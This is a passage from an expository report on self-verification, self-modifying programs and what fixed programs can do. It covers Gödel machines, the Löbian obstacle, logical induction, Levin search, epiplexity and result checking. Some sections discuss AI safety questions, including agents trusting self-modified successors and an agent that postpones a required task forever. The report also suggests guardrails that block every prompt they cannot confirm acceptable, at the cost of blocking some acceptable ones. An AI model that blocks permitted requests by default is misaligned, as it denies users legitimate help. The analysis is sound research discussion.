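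Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory but accepts that it does not yield the single sentence that Gödel's theorem forbids. PA also cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of any system that includes both PA and Con(PA). Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, though it also finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA below that limit.

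An example from Artemov raises doubts about how much assurance a selector proof gives. In it, a program tests whether d is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program writes out the calculation showing this. If it is, the program uses the contradiction to derive that d is not a proof of 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this program always succeeds, so the program passes the same formal test, but the method would work equally well in an inconsistent system.

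Artemov rules it out by also requiring an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency. The formal version shows that this argument uses nothing from outside PA. He rightly points out that the traditional reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, that Con(PA) expresses consistency. Still, the confidence comes from finding the informal argument convincing, including its claim that PA's axioms are true. Someone who doubted those axioms would gain little from the formal part. Artemov does show that "cannot prove its own consistency" is too loose a summary of a theorem about one particular sentence.

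### The Gödel machine

Self-trust becomes a practical question when a program can rewrite itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. This function measures how well the machine is doing and can penalize the use of computing time.

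The searcher generates candidate rewrites and looks for a proof that switching to one now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its first problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

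Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. The option of continuing to search includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching beats continuing already accounts for those rewrites. But the axioms must also be true, at least where they bear on the choice. The toy system that began with "x is even" was consistent but wrong about every number, and a Gödel machine with consistent but false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

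Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. This does not trouble him much, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people do adopt improvements without proof, by trying them out. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues use evidence from tests instead of proof to evaluate agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on programming tasks can poorly predict how well its modified descendants will do, so they judge an agent by its descendants' results.

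### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a difficulty for programs that insist on proof, now known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the program controlling a dam may open a gate only after it has proved in PA that the town below will stay dry. It considers handing control to a faster program that follows the same rule. It cannot examine every future decision of its successor, which will have to deal with weather that has not happened yet. So it needs a general argument:

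1. The successor will open a gate only if it has proved in PA that the town will stay dry.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. So the town will stay dry.

Step 2 is the blanket trust that Löb's theorem rules out. The program still needs some assurance of this kind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a successor with an inconsistent system could prove that any action achieves the goal. The program can justify step 2 if its successor uses a suitably weaker system, but then each later successor must use a system weaker than the one before it.

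This obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is useful. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the obvious reason to expect good ones is that the searcher will have proved them good. The machine would need another argument, for example that a faster searcher leaves more time for the problem solver.

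Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that in one formal model, an agent that simply trusts its successors can put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point may reason that it needn't do so today, because tomorrow's version will make sure that some version does. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

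Several authors have tried to weaken the demand for self-trust or change its form. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows from them. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent must already believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and can extend that belief to other agents' proofs. This describes mathematicians' behavior fairly well, and it avoids the obstacle by dropping the requirement that the agent prove everything it relies on.

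For the dam, proof-carrying code is a simpler solution. The original program checks the successor's proof before each gate opens, so nobody needs a general theorem about all the proofs the successor might find. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar scheme for self-modifying programs, in which each modification carries a proof. The drawback is that the old checker must stay in place, so the successor cannot replace it with one that accepts proofs from a stronger system.

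### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial way around the obstacle that replaces proof with probability. Their program, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. For example, it might give 50% to a claim about a distant digit of a number before it has had time to calculate that digit. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* list this approach among the proposed solutions, along with proofs that an action is safe up to a fixed depth.

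The method works like a betting market. The probability of a statement is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are simple programs, each with its own betting strategy. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. If a reasonably fast program could detect a pattern of error in the prices, a trader could exploit it forever, so the inductor must eventually correct it.

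As a logical inductor working with PA's theorems computes for longer, the probability it assigns to PA having no contradiction shorter than a given length approaches 100%, even if that length grows extremely fast. Its probability for the full statement Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1. It also comes to rely on its future probabilities. Conditional on later giving a statement a probability of at least 80%, it comes to give the statement a probability of roughly 80% or more now.

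This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which is about what a system proves. But an inductor's guarantees apply in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the known algorithm is much too slow to use. An inductor also does not help a dam controller that requires proof before it acts.

### Applying the theorems to AI systems

Gumbau Mezquita's paper on alignment uses Gödel's theorems in addition to a separate argument from Rice's theorem. It argues that any framework adequate for reasoning about an AGI must contain Peano arithmetic, so the framework is incomplete and cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorems do apply here, because the framework is a formal system. But an incomplete framework can still prove many statements. To show that it cannot certify a particular AI system, one would have to show that it cannot prove that system safe.

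Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends the first theorem to guardrails meant to let acceptable prompts through and block undesirable ones. Even if no guardrail can sort prompts perfectly, one could still block every prompt it cannot confirm is acceptable. It would then block some acceptable prompts, just as a type checker rejects some correct programs.

Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (December 2025) uses the second theorem. Ganguly models an agent as a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model of the world, and argues that the agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict a chaotic system, one in which small errors grow exponentially. He or she assumes without proof that the reasoner is consistent and can represent arithmetic, and that a program can list its theorems. An agent built around a theorem prover might satisfy these assumptions. Ganguly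 does not show that language models do, and describes the paper's remarks about them as illustrative.

Even for an agent that satisfies them, the second theorem does not give the result. Ganguly reasons that the agent cannot prove its own consistency and is therefore "not guaranteed" to verify statements about its prediction errors. But PA cannot prove its own consistency either, and it still proves countless statements about all numbers. The agent might likewise be able to prove statements about its prediction errors.

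A simple chaotic system shows this. Suppose a hand on a dial moves in steps, each doubling its angle from the top. An agent that knows the angle to within 1 degree can predict it to within 2 degrees after one step, 4 after two and 8 after three. After four steps, its prediction may be off by 16 degrees. If the agent can tolerate errors below 10 degrees, its limit is exactly three steps, and proving this takes only elementary arithmetic. This example does not refute Ganguly's formal claim, which is about arbitrary environments. But like the halting theorem, that claim is about whether one method can work in all cases, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that self-verification "inevitably" degrades even in highly capable systems.

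*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, draft of September 2026) argues more broadly that every "finite syntactic system", if it is consistent and expressive enough, fails to produce at least one theorem about its own limits. Such a system has finitely many symbols, rewriting rules and starting expressions, and the paper counts AI models, legal systems and economic models as examples. The proof follows Gödel's first theorem, using a sentence that refers to its own unprovability.

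In one of the paper's definitions, Buono wrongly states that a program can decide which statements a system derives because it can list all the derivations. Listing them lets a program confirm that a statement is derivable, but it can't show that a statement is not derivable, since the statement could always appear later in the list. The mistake would also invalidate the paper's own theorem, because a system that could calculate that its Gödel sentence is not derivable would thereby prove the sentence.

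Buono also argues that rules which operate on one expression at a time cannot produce knowledge of the system as a whole. PA's rules work on a few lines at a time, yet PA proves "if PA is consistent, there is a statement that PA does not prove". PA cannot prove the second clause on its own. An inconsistent system proves everything, so that clause is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent. For systems like PA, then, the true part of Buono's claim is Gödel's second theorem, which says that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

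Language models may not meet the theorems' conditions. In an appendix, Buono treats a model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) as a huge table that gives the next word for each text. Buono concedes that such a model may contradict itself from one prompt to another, and that practical models probably fall short of the required expressiveness. A more basic problem is that a language model can print "there are truths I cannot prove" without deriving it from axioms, and no incompleteness theorem prevents a program from printing a sentence. Buono nevertheless concludes that an AI system's statements about its limits must have come from people.

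The appendix then combines the model with a proof checker such as Lean's, and argues that the pair is expressive enough for Gödel's theorems to apply. If the pair counts as proving only what the checker accepts, the theorems apply to the checker's logic, assuming that it is consistent. The model makes no difference, because the same statements would remain unprovable if a human mathematician typed in the proofs. Incompleteness leaves some true statements without a proof but does not make a checker accept false ones, so it does not support Buono's warning that an attacker could use these gaps to make the system give incorrect results.

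## Theory of what one fixed program can come to do

Version (a), that everything a program does follows from its code and its input, holds for every fixed program if the results of chance count as input. People who quote Lovelace usually want a stronger claim, either version (b), that a program does only the tasks its designer had in mind, or version (c), that it cannot outdo or surprise its designer. Neither follows from (a) without further assumptions.

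Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, made this reply in 1960. He called it "intuitively obvious" and "indubitably true" that computers can do only what people program them to do, but added that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". In the passage, reprinted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), Simon argues that people, too, can think, learn and create because of a program, which they get from their biology and which changes as they deal with their surroundings. A computer that did these things would need a program whose behaviour depended heavily on the task and on signs of progress, and that could diagnose its own failures and make changes.

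Simon's comparison assumes that the human mind works like a program, which many of the people he was answering would deny. But his main point does not depend on it. To show that (b) or (c) does not follow from (a), it is enough to find a fixed program that does something its designer did not have in mind or could not have done.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who quoted Simon in their 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, identified two assumptions behind (c). The first is that a programmer who can write down general rules can also foresee their effects after millions of operations. The second is that the programmer could carry out the same operations equally well in his head. The second is false, because the engineers who design pocket calculators can't do long division as fast as the calculators do.

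### Searching for an answer nobody knows

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted in October 1960, Marvin Minsky agreed that a computer can do, "in a sense, only what it is told to do". But a programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can still tell the machine to search through possible answers, as long as there is a systematic way to decide whether a proposed answer is acceptable.

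Turing had given a small example of such a search: finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, then 52, and so on. It stops at its 31st attempt, 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The programmer can write this program without knowing the answer, as long as they know how to add digits and square the result.

Minsky wrote that all problems of this kind are trivial in one sense, because a blind search will eventually find a solution if there is one, but the search can take too long. He estimated that a complete search of checkers involves about 10^40 move choices, and one of chess about 10^120. Even a computer built from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess completely.

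Programmers therefore look for ways to shorten the search. Minsky discusses one called hill-climbing. Suppose a machine has many dials and one meter, and nobody knows how the dials affect the meter. A program can turn each dial slightly, see which changes raise the reading, move in that direction and repeat. The effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of dials. But the program may get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours and still poor. Minsky thinks a worse problem is that on hard tasks most small changes make no difference, so the program wanders without learning anything.

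So a searching program can find what its designer could not, and how often it succeeds depends on the quality of the search and the speed of the machine. The designer still supplies the test, so someone who wants to keep (b) can fairly say that the designer did have the task in mind, which was to find something that passes the test. But (b) is then consistent with a program solving any problem whose answers it can check, including problems that everyone who tried has failed to solve.

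### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing's first reply to Lovelace used universality. The Analytical Engine was universal, so if some machine with a finite number of distinct states can think for itself, in whatever sense, the engine could imitate that machine given enough storage and speed and the right program. Nothing in the engine's design ruled out the ability. The argument does not show that any machine has this ability, but it implies that whether the engine could have it depends on the program, provided the engine has enough storage and speed.

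Universality also counts against (b), because an interpreter can run programs for tasks its author never heard of. Usually someone else wrote those programs, so a defender of (b) could reply that the interpreter only carries out that person's instructions. This reply doesn't apply when the new instructions come from search or learning.

Turing next replied that machines took him "by surprise with great frequency," largely because he hurried his calculations about them. He might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result.

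In this reply, Turing replaced the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new with the complaint that it can never surprise us, which he called "a better variant". This weakens his reply, because surprise depends on the observer as well as the machine. In the voltage example, the surprise comes from Turing's own carelessness, and a throw of a die can surprise people without being original. A result can also be new without being surprising, such as the first proof of a theorem that everyone already believed.

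Turing expected a critic to say that his surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for them. He answered that noticing a surprise takes the same creative act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine did anything original. On originality, he said only that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught or come from following well-known principles. This weakens the critic's case somewhat, because a definition of originality strict enough to exclude every program might also exclude most people. The part of (c) about surprise is false, and the part about originality can't be tested until someone defines the term.

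Turing's best reply was to explain why people believe (c). He thought they assume that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless, and a programmer who knew the code would already know everything the program could produce.

People can know a set of premises without knowing everything that follows from them. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. Anyone who could multiply already had all the premises needed to derive those factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The gap between a program's code and its consequences is wider still, because the halting theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's text even whether the program will stop.

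Turing's last reply concerned machines that learn. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher could use a punishment signal, which makes the behaviour just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal, which makes it more likely. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, though he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

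He saw that this might look like a contradiction, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no way for learning to change them. His answer was that there are two sets of rules. The lasting rules never change, and they govern how experience changes the temporary ones. He compared the lasting rules to the Constitution of the United States. In this report's terms, the lasting rules are the fixed program and the temporary rules are in its memory.

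The designer knows the lasting rules but may know little about the temporary ones. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to know little about what was going on inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

### One rule that learns AND or OR

A very small program is enough to show the two sets of rules at work. Its inputs are the positions of two switches, and it has to answer "yes" or "no". Its memory holds a single number, t, which starts at 0. For each setting of the switches it does the following:

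1. Count how many switches are on.
2. Answer "yes" if the count is at least t, and otherwise "no".
3. Compare the answer with the teacher's. If the program wrongly answered "yes", add 1 to t. If it wrongly answered "no", subtract 1 from t.

Suppose the teacher wants OR, which means "yes" if at least one switch is on. With both switches off, the count is 0 and t is 0, so the program answers "yes". The teacher's answer is "no", so t becomes 1. From then on, the program answers correctly for every setting.

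The program starts again with a teacher who wants AND, which means "yes" only if both switches are on. The first setting again raises t to 1. With one switch on, the count is 1, so the program wrongly answers "yes" and t becomes 2. The program now answers "yes" only when both switches are on.

Both runs use the same three instructions, and neither AND nor OR appears in them. Version (a) always holds, because anyone with the code and the teacher's answers can work out every step. But the code alone does not determine which task the program ends up doing.

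This learner also has narrow limits. If the teacher wants "yes" when exactly one switch is on, no value of t works, because any value that gives "yes" for one switch also gives "yes" for two. The program moves t between 1 and 2 forever. Its designer can list everything it can learn: OR, AND, always "yes" and always "no".

Programs that train neural networks have the same two parts. A fixed training program adjusts a set of numbers, but there may be billions of numbers instead of one, and nobody can list what all their combinations would do. What the program can do then depends far more on the size of the memory and the choice of data than on any list of tasks the designer had in mind. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which also learned by adjusting numbers, falls between the one-number case and the neural network.

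### Levin's universal search

The switch program could search only a handful of behaviours. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a program that searches through all possible programs. It works on any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution, such as finding the factors of a number, where the computer can multiply the factors to check them.

Trying the programs one after another would fail. Some of them never halt, and no checker can identify all of those in advance, so the search would get stuck on the first one that runs forever. Levin's solution was to ration time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version that works in rounds:

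1. Start with a small budget of steps, T.
2. Run each program for its share of the budget. A program that is n bits long gets T/2^n steps, so each extra bit halves the share.
3. Test whatever the programs output. If an output passes the test, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and begin again.

The shares never add up to more than T, as long as the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another.

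Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the time for the test. It gets about one millionth (1/1,048,576) of the steps in each round, so it needs a round of about 1.05 billion steps. The earlier rounds together take about as many steps again, for a total of roughly 2 billion at most. A computer that carries out a billion steps per second would finish in a couple of seconds. The person who wrote the search need not have known how to solve the problem.

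But 20 bits can store only two and a half characters of ordinary text. If the shortest program that solves the problem in 1,000 steps is 40 bits long, the same computer needs about 25 days. At 60 bits it needs about 70,000 years, and at 100 bits about 80 quadrillion years. Chedid notes that this enormous factor limits the method's use in practice.

The factor depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. Suppose there is a fast factoring program that nobody has discovered. Levin's search will run it along with all the others, so the search factors numbers of any size in at most a fixed multiple of that program's time. The class NP consists of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether all of these problems can also be solved quickly, but Levin pointed out that if they can, his search already solves them quickly, apart from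 the constant factor.

In theory, then, a program of about ten lines can outdo its designer at any problem that some program can solve and whose answers can be checked, though in practice it would rarely outdo anyone.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, proposed reducing the factor by reusing earlier solutions. He argued that people don't start from scratch on each new problem, and machines shouldn't either. Suppose the program that solves a problem consists of five 20-bit pieces, each of which the search has already found while solving an easier problem. If the search keeps 32 earlier solutions in a list, it can refer to each one with 5 bits. The new program then takes about 25 bits instead of 100, and the search takes about a minute instead of 80 quadrillion years. Minsky had reported a similar suggestion from John McCarthy, that a search through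 programs should try combinations of useful old programs early.

Another way to shorten the search is to guess better which programs will work. If the search gives the right program a one-in-a-million share of the time, it takes about a million times as long as running that program alone, whatever the program's length. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that large language models can encode probabilities over programs, and examines what happens to Levin's guarantees when such a model replaces a universal Turing machine. A model trained on existing code can give a sensible 1,000-bit program a far larger share than 1/2^1000, but it might give an excellent, unusual program almost no time.

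In 2002, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter found a method that replaces the large factor with 5. It starts from a program known to be correct but perhaps slow. It spends part of its time looking for formal proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time, and most of the rest running the fastest program found so far. The time needed to find the proof becomes a separate amount added to the running time, which grows exponentially with the proof's length but stays the same for larger inputs. The Gödel machine also searches for proofs, but about its own code.

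Chedid offers a simpler variation that supposedly needs time proportional only to the best program's time and the square of the proof's length. This calculation assumes that the search ends within the time the best program takes. But the algorithm cannot examine an n-bit proof until its time limit reaches 2^n, so for most problems the time needed is still exponential in the proof's length.

### The claim that computation adds no information

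A theorem in information theory formalizes Lovelace's claim. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the whole record.

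Suppose a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on f or x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that prints x, add the shortest description of f, and add a fixed instruction to run f on the result. Together they print f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than that. If f takes 5,000 bits to describe and x takes 1,000, the output has a description of about 6,000 bits, even if the output itself is a billion bits long.

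A similar theorem in statistics, the data processing inequality, states that no processing of data can increase the information it carries about its source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these theorems seem to fit ordinary experience badly. Mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms they already have, and programs given only the rules of a game learn strategy by playing against themselves.

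The theorems are correct, but they limit information measured by description length, which is not usually what people want to know about. The smaller factor of 2^67 − 1 has a very short description, "the smallest number above 1 that divides 2^67 − 1", because a short program could find it by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. By this measure, Cole added almost no information to what Lucas had. The measure ignores how long the program has to run, so finding something that was already implied does not count as adding information.

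The amount of information doesn't measure usefulness either. A record of a million coin tosses contains about a million bits of information and is almost useless, while the 20-bit program in the Levin example solves the problem. Its designer could have printed all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits beforehand, including this one, but would not have known which one was useful.

The bound also doesn't restrict a program to the tasks its designer foresaw, because the right-hand side of the inequality includes the input as well as the code, and the input doesn't have to come from the designer. The switch program, for example, learned AND or OR from its teacher. If somebody connects a short learning program to a camera for a year, the bound on what it can produce will come almost entirely from what the camera recorded.

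Even with no input, a program can print parts that take more information to describe than its whole output does. A program that counts 0, 1, 2 and upwards has a very short description, but if it runs long enough it will print the code for every possible program and book. Most of those numbers need a far longer description than the counting program does. This is consistent with the theorem, because picking one number from the list requires specifying its position, which takes as much information as specifying the number itself.

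It would also be hard to use the bound to separate people from programs, because somebody would have to show that a human work contains more information than any short program could produce. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any formal system that proves only truths, there is a length L such that the system can't prove any particular string to have complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long strings are more complex than that. A system with so low a limit could not prove that a particular symphony needs a description longer than a few thousand bits, even if it does.

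### Information for observers with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined a measure that includes it, the logical depth of a string, which is roughly the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program contains the record and copies it out. A table of the factors of many large numbers is probably deep, since nobody knows a short program that produces it quickly.

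Computation can increase a string's depth, although it can't increase its complexity by more than the theorem allows. Bennett proved that a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so depth is evidence of a long computation. A long but pointless calculation can also produce a deep string, so depth isn't evidence of value.

Finzi and colleagues ask what an observer with limited computing time could learn from some data. The observer describes the data in two parts. The first is a program P that captures the patterns and assigns a probability to each possible set of data. The second gives the details that P fails to predict, which takes log(1/P(X)) bits for data X. The best P minimizes the average total length of the two parts while running within the time limit. The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures structure. The average length of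 the second part is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

A computation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. The clearest proof concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. (Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.) If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the output still contains only 256 bits of information by the classical measure. For an observer with limited time, however, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, while its epiplexity is very low because it has no pattern the observer could learn. Turing ran something like this on the Manchester computer. His small program answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone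 to predict its replies to new numbers from those they had seen.

The evidence about structure comes mainly from experiments. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Those three states can combine in eight ways, so eight bits can specify any such rule. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first.

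The networks soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, because its pattern is simple. They made no progress on rule 30, whose result was effectively random for them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing time. Rule 54 produces small shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network without enough computing time to work through all 48 steps can still predict better by learning how the shapes behave. The networks had much to learn only from rule 54, even though all three rules have equally short descriptions.

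In a further test with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly while others worked through the steps in between. With little computing time, the direct networks did better, and they had to learn more and more about the shapes. Above a certain amount of computing time, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and had enough computing time to apply it. The amount of structure in the data therefore depends on the observer's resources.

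A learner can also acquire a method that nobody used to produce its data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever of a reader trying to predict the murderer's name in a detective story. The author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit, but the reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer.

In one experiment, a program produced sequences of symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A network trained on these sequences saw only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program that produced the data never estimated anything. This is evidence against the common view that a model trained on human writing can at best reproduce the abilities that went into the writing, but it doesn't show how far beyond them a model can go.

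Finzi and colleagues think it likely that the best model of some data can exceed the program that produced the data by any amount, but they have not proved this. They did prove, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, that epiplexity can grow without limit as data gets longer, though the guaranteed growth is very slow. They also stress that data with high epiplexity may teach a model nothing relevant to a particular task. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about physics, concludes only that a fixed procedure can bring out structure that was already in the data but that a limited observer could not have used before.

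A defender of (c) might object that the designer, unlike an ordinary observer, has the code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, makes a related point about simulated crises. A model can learn a lot from a simulator's output, but if it also gets the source code, the amount left to learn can collapse. This helps the defender only when the designer has enough compute to run the code. Anyone can memorise the eight bits of rule 54, but to find out how a particular row will look after 48 steps, they still have to work through the steps or learn how the shapes behave.

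## Programs built to check results and proofs

Levin's search stops only when an output passes a test, so it checks answers it has produced itself. That refutes version (f), that no program can check a given piece of its own output, at least for problems with an obvious test. Computer scientists have also found tests that take much less computation than the work they check, and ways to check answers to problems that seem to have no test. Some have written proof checkers and then used the same logic to prove properties of the checkers' own code, which bears on version (e), that no program can check itself.

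### Checking a matrix product

To multiply two matrices A and B, you pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For n-by-n matrices this takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a program's product C of two matrices, A and B, with much less computation than multiplying them again. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) describes how the checker picks a random column of numbers v and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. If C is right, the two sides are equal for every v.

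Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but a faulty program gives (4, 6) and (10, 13). If the entries of v are 0 or 1, there are four possible choices:

| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | caught |
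| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | caught |

A program can check a claimed matrix product AB = C by choosing a random column v of 0s and 1s and testing whether A(Bv) = Cv. For matrices of any size, this test misses an error at most half the time. Suppose C is wrong somewhere in its jth column, and pair up the possible choices of v so that the two in each pair differ only in their jth entry. Changing that entry changes A(Bv) and Cv by different amounts, so they can't be equal for both members of the pair. After 20 rounds with new random columns, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million.

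Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications, or 3 million when n is 1,000. For decades nobody knew whether multiplying two matrices had to take more steps than this, because researchers kept finding faster methods. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the proof that settled the question. The proof, which OpenAI released in November 2026 with the exponent formalized in Lean, shows that the number of steps must grow about as fast as n^2.25. For large enough matrices, checking a product therefore provably takes fewer steps than computing it.

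The checker picks v at random after it receives C, because a program that had access to v in advance could produce a wrong C that passes the check.

### Asking the program more questions

Freivalds' test depends on a special property of matrices. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, defined a result checker for problems in general. The checker gets one input, x, and a program that it can run but whose code it does not examine. It can run the program on x and on any other inputs it chooses, and then gives the verdict "correct" or "buggy". It has to meet two conditions:

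- If the program is right on every input, the verdict is "correct" with high probability.
- If the program's answer for x is wrong, the verdict is "buggy" with high probability.

If a program is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take less time than solving the problem, not counting the program's runs. Otherwise a checker could solve the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

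One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. If the program answers "different", there seems to be nothing to check. Trying every way of matching up the points would show whether the answer is right, but 20 points can be matched in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways.

To check a program's answer that two networks are different, the checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program answers "same" exactly when the coin chose the first one. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about the coin toss, so each answer has only a 50% chance of agreeing with it. A wrong answer of "different" therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing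 20 rounds.

If the program answers "same", the checker asks it further questions to match the points of the two networks. It marks a point in the first network and a candidate in the second, then asks whether the marked networks are still the same. Once it has matched all the points, it compares the lines itself. If either step fails, it reports the program as "buggy". The checker can therefore catch the program's mistakes without its own fast method for solving the problem.

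A grant abstract on Grantome presents this kind of checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. A check guarantees that the answer for a given input is correct, but not that the program is right on other inputs, so it is a much smaller job than verifying every program. Still, Dumas and Kaltofen note that a checker that keeps rerunning a program may take longer than the original computation did.

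### Correcting an answer with random questions

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that such questions can sometimes repair a wrong answer as well as detect it. Suppose a program has to find the last two digits of 37 × x, for x from 0 to 99. It is right except at x = 12, where it gives 45 instead of 44.

To correct the program's answer for x, a second program picks a random number r and runs the first program on r and x − r (adding 100 if x − r is negative). It then adds the two answers and keeps the last two digits. For example, if x = 12 and r = 30, it runs the first program on 30 and 82. The answers are 10 and 34, which add up to the correct answer, 44. The second program uses the first program's answer for 12 only if r is 12 or 0.

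If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each round gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, because r and x − r are each equally likely to be any input. If the correcting program runs five rounds and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in 10,000. This holds for every x, including those the original program always gets wrong.

The method requires the program to be right on most inputs. If the program is meant to multiply by 37, a tester can get evidence of this by checking whether the answers at random r and s add up to the answer at r + s. A program that multiplied by 38 would also pass that test, so the tester also checks that the answer rises by 37 when r rises by 1. The method can't be used for the many problems that have no such relation between the answers for different inputs.

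### Answers that come with evidence

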